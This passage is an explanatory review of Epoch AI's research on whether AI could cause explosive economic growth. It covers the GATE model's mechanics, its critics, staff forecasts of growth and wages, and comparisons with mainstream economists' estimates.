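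Later work by growth economists supports Clancy on timing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of "weak links" are automated, which delays the large gains. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, likewise conclude that weak links moderate the growth explosion. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the GATE model produces surges in growth more easily than expected.

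### The other six objections

The difficulty of alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, would slow growth by keeping humans involved in tasks. If models keep inventing facts, for example, someone has to check their work. That means a larger $f$ in the formula. With 25% of tasks left to humans and $\rho=-2$, output rises only eightfold. The authors agree that this could block explosive growth, but they consider both values pessimistic.

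Official statistics might also miss the growth. The review found that later revisions to GDP in rich countries show little systematic bias, and that counting free digital content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. These small corrections apply to an economy growing at 2.5% a year, so they are weak evidence of how well statisticians would measure growth of 30%.

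Harder research would block the first argument only if ideas ran out much faster than Bloom's estimate implies, or if $\beta$ were low. Even then, the digital workforce could grow. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports limited evidence that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent rapid acceleration after full automation. Productivity across the whole economy may behave differently. Trammell said on Epoch AI's podcast that the standard model sets no hard limit on how much research can run in parallel.

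One objection is that people may always prefer human therapists, teachers or chess champions. The authors guess that this preference would keep 5–10% of tasks from being automated. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, output could still rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Another objection is that electricity and computers didn't accelerate growth, but neither could replace labor in general. Physical limits might also constrain growth, but the authors calculate that computers on Earth could in principle run $10^{17}$ digital workers, about ten million times the human population.

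### From nine small risks to even odds

None of the nine objections gets more than a one-in-three chance of being decisive, but together they matter a great deal. At the midpoint of each range, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is $0.785^5 \times 0.945^4$, or about 24%, if the objections are independent. If the risks overlapped completely, so that the smaller ones came true only along with the largest, the chance would be about 78%.

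Erdil and Besiroglu expect the objections to overlap a good deal. Several work only if tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so evidence on that point would strengthen or weaken all of them. And if AI is very good at solving problems, it will probably find ways around many bottlenecks at once. Clancy sees the obstacles as more separate, with materials holding back one sector, regulation another and slow experiments a third. Sectors that avoided these obstacles would become cheap and shrink as a share of GDP. He puts the chance of explosive growth, given AI that can do most or all human tasks, at 10–20%, while Erdil and Besiroglu call anything below 20% unreasonably low.

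The paper gives two different estimates of the odds of explosive growth. The introduction gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. The discussion section says that explosive growth is "about as likely as not", meaning 33–66%, if AI that can do most or all work arrives this century. The first estimate has to allow for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive by then, but the two are compatible because the 33–66% range is so wide. In the debate with Clancy, for instance, Besiroglu gave an 80% chance that such AI would arrive and a 65% chance of explosive growth if it did, which gives a 52% chance of both, though he required the growth to last a decade.

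He was less consistent on Hear This Idea, where he put the chance of explosive growth at about 75% if the AI arrives and close to 80% overall. Taken literally, those figures would make explosive growth likelier without such AI than with it. Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, gives the odds as both "about even" and "perhaps slightly better than even". Later work can easily repeat only one version. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites only the even odds for the century.

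### Hammond's critique

The economist Samuel Hammond challenged the method in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), arguing that the models assume their conclusion. If output is exactly proportional to capital, growth is steady. If the exponent on capital is slightly below 1, growth fades, and if it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates toward infinite output. This "knife-edge" complaint applies more to the digital workforce argument than to the increasing-returns argument, which works for any $\beta$ above 0.68. Even for the digital workforce, returns slightly below constant would make growth fade gradually, possibly after some years above 30%.

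Hammond's doubts about the 0.32 are harder to answer. He expects the returns to research to fall toward zero without a major breakthrough, in which case $\beta$ alone would have to exceed 1. He also questions whether increasing returns in one firm add up to increasing returns for the economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it expands, but people tire of pizza and turn to hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help with making hamburgers. The review's model can't represent this because it has a single $A$ for the whole economy.

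He prefers a view of history in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. AI would then increase that yearly amount, causing a dramatic but temporary speed-up. He struggles to imagine 30% growth "on a sustained basis", and dismisses the Chinese precedent because China was catching up from a much lower base. But the review's definition of explosive growth requires only one year above 30%, so the temporary speed-up he expects could meet it if it were large enough.

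The July 2024 revision doesn't cite Hammond. Clancy had already raised a similar doubt with Besiroglu, warning that simplifications that are harmless at 2% growth may not be at 20%. Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated this much before, so the idea deserves to be judged on its merits. This fairly answers anyone who dismisses explosive growth as unprecedented, but it gives no reason to think that $\beta$ and $\lambda/\phi$ would keep their present values in an economy run by AI. The review itself gives this extrapolation as a reason to avoid high confidence.

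## The GATE model: from spending on computing to economic growth

GATE calculates the price of a digital worker and the pace of automation from how much the world invests in AI, whereas the 2023 review took both as given. Spending on chips and research lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

### From a dollar to an automated task

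At the start of a simulation, in 2025, a dollar's worth of AI hardware performs about $10^{18}$ operations a year. Erdil and colleagues based this figure in *GATE* on an Nvidia H100 chip costing $40,000. Money can also go into research on hardware and algorithms. Hardware research improves only new chips, while better algorithms get more out of every chip, including those already running. Both kinds of research follow the semi-endogenous equation, so progress gets harder, and both have a ceiling. Effective compute is the number of raw operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

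Buying chips quickly costs extra because chip factories take years to build. Under the default formula, adding 10% to the world's stock of chips in a year costs about a third more than the normal price, and adding 100% costs ten times the normal price. About 30% of the stock wears out each year.

Effective compute then goes either to training new AI systems or to running existing ones. Training determines which tasks AI can do. GATE ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest for AI and assumes that AI can do 10% of them at the start. That share, $f$, stays flat until training reaches a threshold $C_0$, and then rises with the logarithm of training compute $C$ until AI can do everything at $C_1$:

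$$f = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\log C - \log C_0}{\log C_1 - \log C_0}$$

The default for $C_1$ is $10^{36.5}$ operations, which comes from Cotra's comparisons of AI training with the human brain and with evolution. The "FLOP gap" is the number of powers of ten between $C_0$ and $C_1$ (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). The narrower the gap, the later automation starts and the faster it then moves. The default gap is about six powers of ten, so each tenfold increase in training past the threshold automates another 15% of tasks. The model's builders say they have only weak evidence for this default gap.

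The default threshold is more than 70,000 times the largest training run at the start. However, AI can also handle tasks somewhat beyond its training if it uses more computation on each one, for example by trying many answers and choosing the best. In GATE, using 100 times more computation per task makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training, and extra computation can make up for a shortfall of up to about 300-fold. A training run about 230 times the initial one is therefore enough to pass the threshold, which helps explain why growth takes off so early in the simulations.

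### From digital workers to output

GATE uses the compute left over from training to run digital workers. The number of digital workers on a task, $N_i$, is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute one worker needs, which ranges from $10^{15}$ operations a year for the easiest task to $10^{24}$ for the hardest. At initial prices, the hardware for one digital worker costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest.

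On a task that AI can do, human workers $L_i$ and digital workers simply add up. On the others there are only humans:

$$T_i = \begin{cases} L_i + N_i & \text{if AI can do task } i\\ L_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tasks then combine into effective labor, $E$, which combines with capital to make output:

$$E = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad Y = A\,E^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

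Users can add a fixed input such as land, but its default weight is zero. TFP, $A$, never changes.

| Setting | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | $10^{36.5}$ operations | $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$ |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the initial distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Substitution parameter, $\rho$ | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 |
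| Capital's exponent, $\alpha$ | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Initial spending on AI hardware | $200 billion a year | $50 billion to $800 billion |
| Yearly discount on future well-being | 5% | 3% to 7% |

### The planner

In GATE, a single imaginary planner makes every choice for the whole world. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. The planner also splits compute between training and running AI, and assigns people to tasks. The planner makes these choices to maximize a typical household's lifetime well-being.

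Economists often use such planners so they can solve a model without making assumptions about how firms compete. But unlike real investors, GATE's planner knows in advance exactly how much compute full automation will take, and counts every benefit to society as a return on the investment. It therefore makes sense for the planner to spend enormous sums years before they produce much.

The software finds the best plan by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting 160 years of decisions in whatever direction raises well-being. This method can go wrong, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result still appears. Epoch also says that GATE's outputs depend on its assumptions and aren't the institute's own forecasts.

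### Growth of 23% in 2027

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50–70% of tasks. The simulated world economy grows by 23% in 2027. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or about 24% of GWP. Much of that money would cover the added cost of expanding quickly, since at very fast rates of expansion, doubling a year's chip purchases raises their cost about 16-fold.

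The Baumol effect ought to hold growth back when people still do 70% of tasks. If AI supplies unlimited labor for the other 30%, effective labor rises at most about 2.5-fold at $\rho=-0.65$ under the review's formula for partial automation, or 1.7-fold if displaced workers can't move to other tasks. GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated, so only a 1.9-fold gain remains when workers can move freely. If capital keeps pace and output rises as much as effective labor, that gain allows about three and a half years of 20% growth, after which growth fades unless AI takes over more tasks.

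Further automation brings larger gains. Raising the share of automated tasks from 30% to 60% can multiply effective labor by about four, and raising it from 60% to 90% can multiply it by about 34. Each step takes roughly 100 times more training compute, so growth can accelerate even if automation advances steadily.

Potlogea and Ho conclude that Baumol effects are weaker than they had expected. The arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion, because the growth rate depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent. Spread over 20 years, the same 1.9-fold gain would add only about 3.2% a year. GATE reaches 20% growth at 30% automation because its planner invests a quarter of world output to reach that level quickly.

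### Three ways to slow it down

Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 figure "far too aggressive to be plausible". The team built three optional add-ons to moderate such results, which are off by default.

The first, the R&D wedge, represents a company's inability to capture all the benefits of its research, because competitors learn from it. The wedge makes the planner underestimate what research will achieve, by a factor of 8 by default, and the planner never corrects this error. On its own, the wedge barely changes investment in 2025.

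The second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI gets stuck at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it eventually does them all. Together with a wedge of 10, this uncertainty cuts initial AI investment from 24% of GWP to about 15%. Full automation turns out to be possible in every simulation, so the add-on can show how doubt delays investment but not what happens if full automation is impossible.

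The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks, so the bottlenecks are as tight as possible for a given $\rho$.

With all three add-ons switched on, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their 20th-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any one of the three simplifications, but it is little evidence about obstacles that the add-ons don't represent.

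### What the model leaves out

The largest omission that makes GATE's growth projections cautious is AI's effect on general productivity. In the model, research improves chips and algorithms, but AI never invents a better drug, engine or factory layout. GATE therefore leaves out the 2023 review's increasing-returns argument, partly because increasing returns often lead to infinite output in finite time, which the model's solution method can't handle.

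Most of the other omissions make growth look faster or earlier than it would be:

- **Robots.** Software alone can replace a person at any task, including mining and nursing. In practice, someone would have to build the machines.
- **Regulation.** Users can mimic a cap on training runs or a tax on hardware, but no rule keeps AI out of courts or hospitals.
- **Data.** More compute always brings more ability, even where training data is scarce. Data on physical work is especially expensive to collect.
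- **New tasks.** The list of tasks is fixed. If the economy kept creating work that only people could do, full automation might never arrive.
- **Limits on huge training runs.** Work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph found that moving data between chips could severely limit runs beyond $10^{28}$ to $10^{31}$ operations. With GATE's defaults, full automation takes at least $10^{30}$ physical operations, even with the best possible algorithms and the most computation per task.

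The effect of leaving out market structure is harder to judge. Powerful firms might hold back AI services to keep prices high, which would slow growth. A race between firms could raise investment but also waste money on duplicate training runs. Without markets, GATE also has no wages or interest rates, so nobody can check it against what financial markets currently expect.

### Reviewers and critics

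Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch, admired its treatment of AI technology and recommended publication. His main worry was that $\rho$ is fixed. AI that starts with routine tasks may at first make experienced staff more valuable, then later replace or supervise them. He thought many of GATE's qualitative results could change if the relationship between people and AI changes in this way. Companies don't bear all the risks they create, so he also doubted that they necessarily do too little AI research, as the R&D wedge assumes.

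The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin criticized the model more harshly in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They put the chance of 20% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimate. Benzell objected that the model uses a single $\rho$ for every pair of tasks. He said the tasks in most pairs may substitute for each other quite well, but the few pairs that don't will cause the bottlenecks, so users should choose a much lower $\rho$ than the average pair suggests.

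They also tried the online version. When Fradkin reduced the FLOP gap setting from 0.55 to 0.4, the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could matter this much. When Benzell chose the highest permitted compute requirement for full automation, growth still reached 10% around 2030. He argued that a model like this should at least allow for the possibility of no takeoff.

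Benzell also criticized how GATE handles saving. He had advised Besiroglu to let users set the saving rate directly, because the planner's preferences determine it in a confusing and unrealistic way. If AI moves income from workers to owners of capital, total saving will depend on how much those owners spend and on government deficits. GATE has only one household, so it can't represent either. Both economists still valued the model for putting technologists' assumptions in a form that economists can argue with.

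Some AI researchers think GATE is much too cautious. They expect AI to improve its own algorithms so fast that its abilities grow explosively without many more chips or much prior economic growth. This is practically impossible in GATE, where software research depends on money and a tenfold increase in spending speeds up progress by only about 38%. Potlogea and Ho note that software could improve by several powers of ten in a year only if the whole economy were growing by more than about 1,000%.

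### The model against 2025 and 2026

Actual investment in AI has grown very fast but is still far below what the planner would choose. The investment research firm TS Lombard expected about $800 billion of spending on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026). That is four times GATE's starting figure for hardware, but about one thirtieth of the $25 trillion that the planner would have spent a year earlier.

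The United States accounts for most of the boom. Epoch AI estimates that investment in computing infrastructure, including ordinary business computing, reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates the AI-related part at about 0.8% of GDP by counting hardware spending above its 2015–2022 trend as AI. Using a broader measure, Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, calculates that five large cloud companies made about $150 billion of capital investments that quarter, equal to about 2% of US GDP. Even this is less than a tenth of the share that GATE's planner would devote to AI.

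World growth has hardly changed. The International Monetary Fund put it at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Faulty statistics explain very little of the gap. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points, because they miss most of the value Nvidia adds when it designs chips, has foreign contractors make them and sells them abroad.

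These figures are strong evidence against GATE as a forecast of investment, but a weaker test of its link between automation and growth. In the model, growth follows investment, so a world that invests far less should also grow far less. Nobody has measured what share of tasks AI can now do in GATE's sense, so the claim of 20% growth at 30% automation remains untested.

Potlogea and Ho offer several explanations for the investment gap. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or find such a large change hard to believe. GATE might also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so even a very large investment could pay off if it brought full automation forward.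 They add that any case for spending more has to be weighed against AI's harms.

GATE's developers also defend learning from the model despite its bad numbers. They started with a standard growth model, added the engineering of AI and used the best available estimates, and growth usually accelerated a great deal. They argue that adding obstacles until the results looked normal would have meant choosing the answer in advance. Since critics attack GATE as both too bold and too cautious, they recommend moderate confidence. They reject putting the chance that growth above 30% a year is possible this century below 1% or above 99%.

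GATE does support that modest conclusion. Someone who is nearly certain that explosive growth can't happen has to say which of the model's assumptions fails, and the critics' best candidates are its treatment of robots, of a few very tight bottlenecks and of tasks that AI never masters. Critics fault the model from both sides, but that doesn't show that its errors cancel out. Automation is so fast in GATE because of the planner's investment, which is also the part of the model that has fitted the facts worst.

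## What team members forecast for growth, jobs and wages

GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. A week after its release, two of its builders compared their own expectations on Epoch's podcast, and neither thought growth of even 5% was likely before 2035. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Barnett represented roughly the slowest and fastest forecasts at the institute. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do any work a person can.

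| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median or most likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | March 2025 | Growth above 5% for a couple of years running, about 35 years away |
| Barnett | March 2025 | The same milestone in 10–15 years; growth above 30% in 20 years or slightly more |
| Besiroglu and Erdil | April 2025 | AGI in 2045 or later, with an economy that doubles every year or two |
| Sevilla | September 2025 | Most likely path: 4% US growth by 2030 and 10% growth by 2035; median perhaps a decade later |

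These are personal views. Epoch AI as a whole doesn't necessarily endorse the posts in its newsletter, according to its *Gradient Updates* page.

### Why Erdil expected a long wait

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI automates all remote work, meaning every job that someone could do entirely through a computer, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten. He estimated that such work pays about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and assumed AI would earn that much revenue once it did all of it. Nvidia's revenue would reach that figure in seven or eight years at its recent exponential pace. But internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since. Erdil prefers a curve in which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so that seven doublings take more than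 25 years, compared with seven years at a constant pace.

In his second argument, he assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. He estimated that all of Nvidia's data center chips at the end of 2024 had about one two-thousandth of the computing power of all human brains. With twenty more years of falling chip prices, plus spending of $10 trillion a year, chips would have about ten times as much as all human brains.

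He based that assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers do best at things evolution never optimized people for. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic but less than ten times faster at tasks like researching a question online.

Revenue is a poor gauge of automation if AI costs much less than the workers it replaces. An AI that did all remote work for a tenth of the wages would bring in $2 trillion, a level that Nvidia's exponential trend reaches about three years before it reaches the full wages. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But its tests covered mathematics, science and games of skill, which Erdil considers much easier for AI than ordinary work.

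Erdil has repeatedly shortened his forecasts. Before he studied AI, he might have said 30% growth was 200 years away. In November 2023, he thought AI that could do any remote job was about 40 years away. He lowered that to about 30 years in the March 2025 podcast and about 20 in the April newsletter. The main reason he gave on the podcast was that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted.

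### Explosive growth after a slow start

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil and Besiroglu expected explosive growth but thought it was decades away. These views are compatible because they expected the growth to come only after AI can do most jobs. Until automation is broad, the tasks that people still do limit output. Rapid growth also needs more chips, factories and power plants, which AI can build quickly only once it works throughout the economy.

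Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Erdil and Barnett wrote in early 2025, argues against the popular view that AI will first automate research and the discoveries will then transform everything else. US labor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and a similar amount to public research, or about 20% of the growth in total. Around half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment per worker.

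I suspect this accounting understates the contribution of research. In the standard growth model, adding machines eventually stops raising output per worker unless technology improves, so without new ideas, much of the growth from capital deepening would have ended. Erdil and Barnett partly answer this objection by calculating that, even if research explained all TFP growth, a 1% rise in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% rise in labor would.

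They also think researchers are hard for AI to replace. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, but for only one of the five most important. By the time AI could do the rest, it could do most other jobs too.

AI research might be an exception, since AI could improve its own algorithms without waiting for new factories. Erdil and Barnett replied that researchers also need computing power for experiments. If researchers and computing power carry equal weight, an unlimited number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips speeds up progress by a factor of at most $2^{-1/\rho}$, where $\rho$ reflects how easily one input can replace the other. That is about fivefold at the elasticity of substitution of 0.7 they cite from US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reply to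 their essay, uses the example of $\rho=-0.2$, which gives a limit of about thirtyfold. Nobody has a good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research. In April 2025 Erdil gave a chance of about 10% that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much more computing power.

### How much remote work could add

In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, from early 2025, Barnett estimated how much US output would grow if AI automated only remote work. He used a language model to classify the tasks in US occupations and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. He assumed that AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000 and that half the displaced people moved to other tasks. US output roughly doubles if remote and in-person work are poor substitutes for each other ($\sigma=0.5$), and grows more than tenfold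 if they are very good substitutes ($\sigma=10$). Over a decade, the first result means growth of about 7% a year and the second more than 25%.

Barnett thought the higher figure more likely, partly because about a third of US workers went remote in 2020 and GDP fell by only about 9%. This is weak evidence, because the pandemic showed that many people could do their usual work from home, but not that extra remote work can replace nursing or construction. Barnett acknowledged that the share of remote tasks might simply be larger than it looks, and argued that the gains would be very large in that case too.

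*Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that $\sigma$ can fall as remote work expands. Its example is an economy of accountants and bricklayers. Customers readily switch to whichever service gets cheaper, so at first the overall elasticity is about 10, as in Barnett's optimistic case. But each firm needs some in-person work that remote work can't replace. As remote work multiplies, this need becomes the bottleneck, and in one version output stops growing at 2.3 times its starting level. Data from small changes in remote work therefore can't establish what a thousandfold increase would do.

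### Sevilla's path to 2040

In September 2025, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, extrapolated current trends in *AI in 2040*. They expected AI companies' revenue to reach several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030 and US growth to rise from 2% to about 4%. They also expected AI to be able to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person around 2034 or 2035, though one of them gave a 90% range of 2027 to 2050.

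The 4% figure looks hard to reach through AI revenue alone. If revenue doubled from $300 billion to $600 billion in a year, and the whole increase counted as new US output, it would add about one percentage point to growth in a $30 trillion economy. The rest would have to come from building data centers or from benefits to AI's customers.

The 10% figure for 2035 fits the growth arithmetic better. Sevilla started from an estimate that remote-only tasks take up about 30% of US working time. Automating that share of tasks in GATE produces the 2.5-fold gain calculated earlier, which is 9.5% a year over a decade, or about 5.6% if displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Sevilla thought 30% growth would require robots, and the two imagined hundreds of millions of them by 2038. They declined to forecast beyond 2040.

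Edelman's main disagreement with GATE was over investment. GATE's planner invests based on the eventual payoff, whereas Edelman thought investors would spend some multiple of current revenue, perhaps ten times. Construction time would also slow the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in computing adds a year to the lead time, which delays one very large cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

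In the scenario they consider most likely, AI would also do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, with guidance from mathematicians. Erdil would say this matters little for growth, because mathematicians earn a tiny share of the world's wages.

Sevilla and Edelman also expected high unemployment and widespread loss of skilled work before robots arrived. An untrained person with a phone could do a technician's job by following an AI's instructions, so many more people could do the work, but it would pay less. They thought AI would dominate elections by 2030.

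### Wages below the cost of food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gave a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below the minimum needed to survive within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. With the production function used earlier, that is

$$w = (1-\alpha)\,A\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

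AI workers count toward $L$. If they make the workforce ten times larger while machines and technology stay the same, wages fall by about 55% at $\alpha=0.35$. More machines or better technology can reverse the fall, and Barnett thought wages might hold up for many years. But in the long run, technology approaches physical limits and nobody can produce more land. Wages then fall toward the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

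Some economists answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work that would displace more other output if AI did it than if people did. Barnett replied, correctly, that this guarantees gains from trade but not that the pay will buy enough food.

His one-in-three chance of a wage collapse within 20 years depends on AI workers multiplying faster than the machines and infrastructure they use, and his long-run argument gives it little support. The forecast also fits poorly with his other views. In March 2025 he expected AI capable of driving explosive growth to arrive in 10 to 15 years. For the chance of a collapse by 2045 to be one in three, wages would have to collapse soon after such AI arrives in perhaps half of cases. Yet he also wrote that wages would probably hold up for many years after it spread.

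The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less bleak result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He also ties wages to the cost of the computing that could do the same work. But in his model, output is eventually linear in computing and labor, so extra AI workers don't crowd people out of scarce land.

Six months after announcing Mechanize, its three founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), wrote in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below subsistence. In April of that year, Besiroglu had said that wages would rise. But the founders still expected people to live well on investments and government transfers, and they called a tenfold rise in GDP "a very conservative estimate".

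Their model for this is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous benefits. They note that rich countries have spent a growing share of GDP on welfare for a century. But throughout that century those governments depended on their citizens' work and taxes, and full automation would remove much of that dependence. The founders concede that people with no capital might even starve, though they think the risk is small in rich democracies, where a minority of the world's people live.

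### What the present staff add

Trammell's main contribution is a reason to expect slower technological progress even after AI automates research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. Two identical factories produce twice as much as one, but two identical research teams may make the same discovery, in which case the second copy is nearly worthless.

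The semi-endogenous research equation allows for some duplication of effort, because progress rises with $R^{\lambda}$ and $\lambda$ can be less than one, but it sets no limit on how much additional researchers can speed up progress. At $\lambda=0.5$, a million times more researchers still make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell says the equation is missing a parameter for parallelization technology, the ability to divide research, coordinate the parts and recombine the results. If a tenth of the work on a discovery had to happen in sequence, for example, unlimited researchers could finish it at most ten times sooner.

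Sevilla and Edelman had argued about how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Edelman suggested that a thousand times more researchers might produce a decade of progress in a year, then settled on about three years' worth for a typical field. Trammell's argument supports Sevilla's doubts, but how much delay it implies depends on how well AI workers can coordinate. They might share results more easily than people do, or think faster, which would shorten the sequential steps too. The limit applies only to discoveries. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that robots could still make the economy grow very fast by doing physical work.

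Epoch AI also studies the effects AI is already having. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. This is evidence that AI replaces some human work, but it doesn't show how much or whether anyone lost a job.

An October 2026 report estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents that use efficient open models. An agent isn't necessarily a digital worker, since it may fail at tasks that a person would finish.

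According to the August 2026 report on Nvidia's missing income, official figures have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points so far, and the gap could reach two points by 2028. If it does, official figures could leave out half of the 4% growth that Sevilla and Edelman expected by 2030.

### The economists' case for 4–5%

The macroeconomist Ben Moll and Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics (*What remains scarce after AGI*, 2026), agree that AI's abilities are exploding. But in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies, though not as a forecast.

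They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, which is already an enormous change. At 16.6% a year, it grows tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. They accept that a textbook model can produce such growth once machines replace labor, but argue that it would happen in practice only if five assumptions all hold.

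The first is fast automation throughout the economy. GATE assumes this, since its software can do any job once it has been trained enough. The second is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Suppose AI makes goods that account for 30% of spending ten times cheaper, and people consume everything in fixed proportions. Total output rises by only 37%, because the other 70% costs as much as before. Spread over 15 years, that adds about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. Together with ordinary growth of 2%, this gives roughly the Moll–Imas baseline. Moll and Imas expect much of the economy to stay in that other 70% because some jobs are messy, some physical inputs are scarce, and people want some services from other people.

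The third assumption is that someone buys the extra output and that firms invest to produce it. GATE's single household and all-knowing planner guarantee both. The fourth is that AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value, a risk GATE leaves out. The fifth is that AI automates research, and that technology then advances explosively.

The fifth isn't strictly necessary, because growth becomes explosive in both GATE and the review's digital workforce argument even though total factor productivity stays constant. The first three weaken Epoch's models much more, especially over 15 years, because each of them can delay growth even if AI is ready.

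On timing, Moll and Imas are closer to Epoch's researchers than to its model. Erdil's median forecast was that growth would stay below 5% until about 2060, so he was no more optimistic than they are about the next 15 years. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, whereas the review's even odds are for the whole century. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. All the forecasts in the table above are consistent with them winning, but so is growth of 14%, which would show their baseline to be badly wrong.

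### Where the forecasts fall

The economist Tom Cunningham has collected forecasts of AI's effect on growth for 2025–2035. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two separate groups. Almost all economists expect an effect below 3% a year, while AI insiders expect much more, possibly as much as 30%. Moll and Imas expect growth two to three points above today's, which is near the top of the economists' range. Erdil's forecast for that decade also fits with the economists' forecasts, while Sevilla's 10% for 2035 lies between the two groups. Only GATE's default run is close to the top of the insiders' range.

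Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI raises GDP in 2030 by 1.6% in a modest scenario, 8.3% in a substantial one and 32% in an extreme one. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. Sevilla's forecast of 4% growth by 2030 fits the substantial scenario, in which AI adds about two percentage points to annual growth over four years. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and growth reaches 15% a year, which is still slower than in GATE's default run.

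In the extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, but pay in other occupations is 34% higher because AI makes physical work more valuable. The wage collapse Barnett describes would require AI that can also do physical work, and Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics. In all three scenarios, faster research raises labor productivity by less than 1% by 2030. This is consistent with Erdil and Barnett's emphasis on broad automation over research, though the model omits some feedback between the two.

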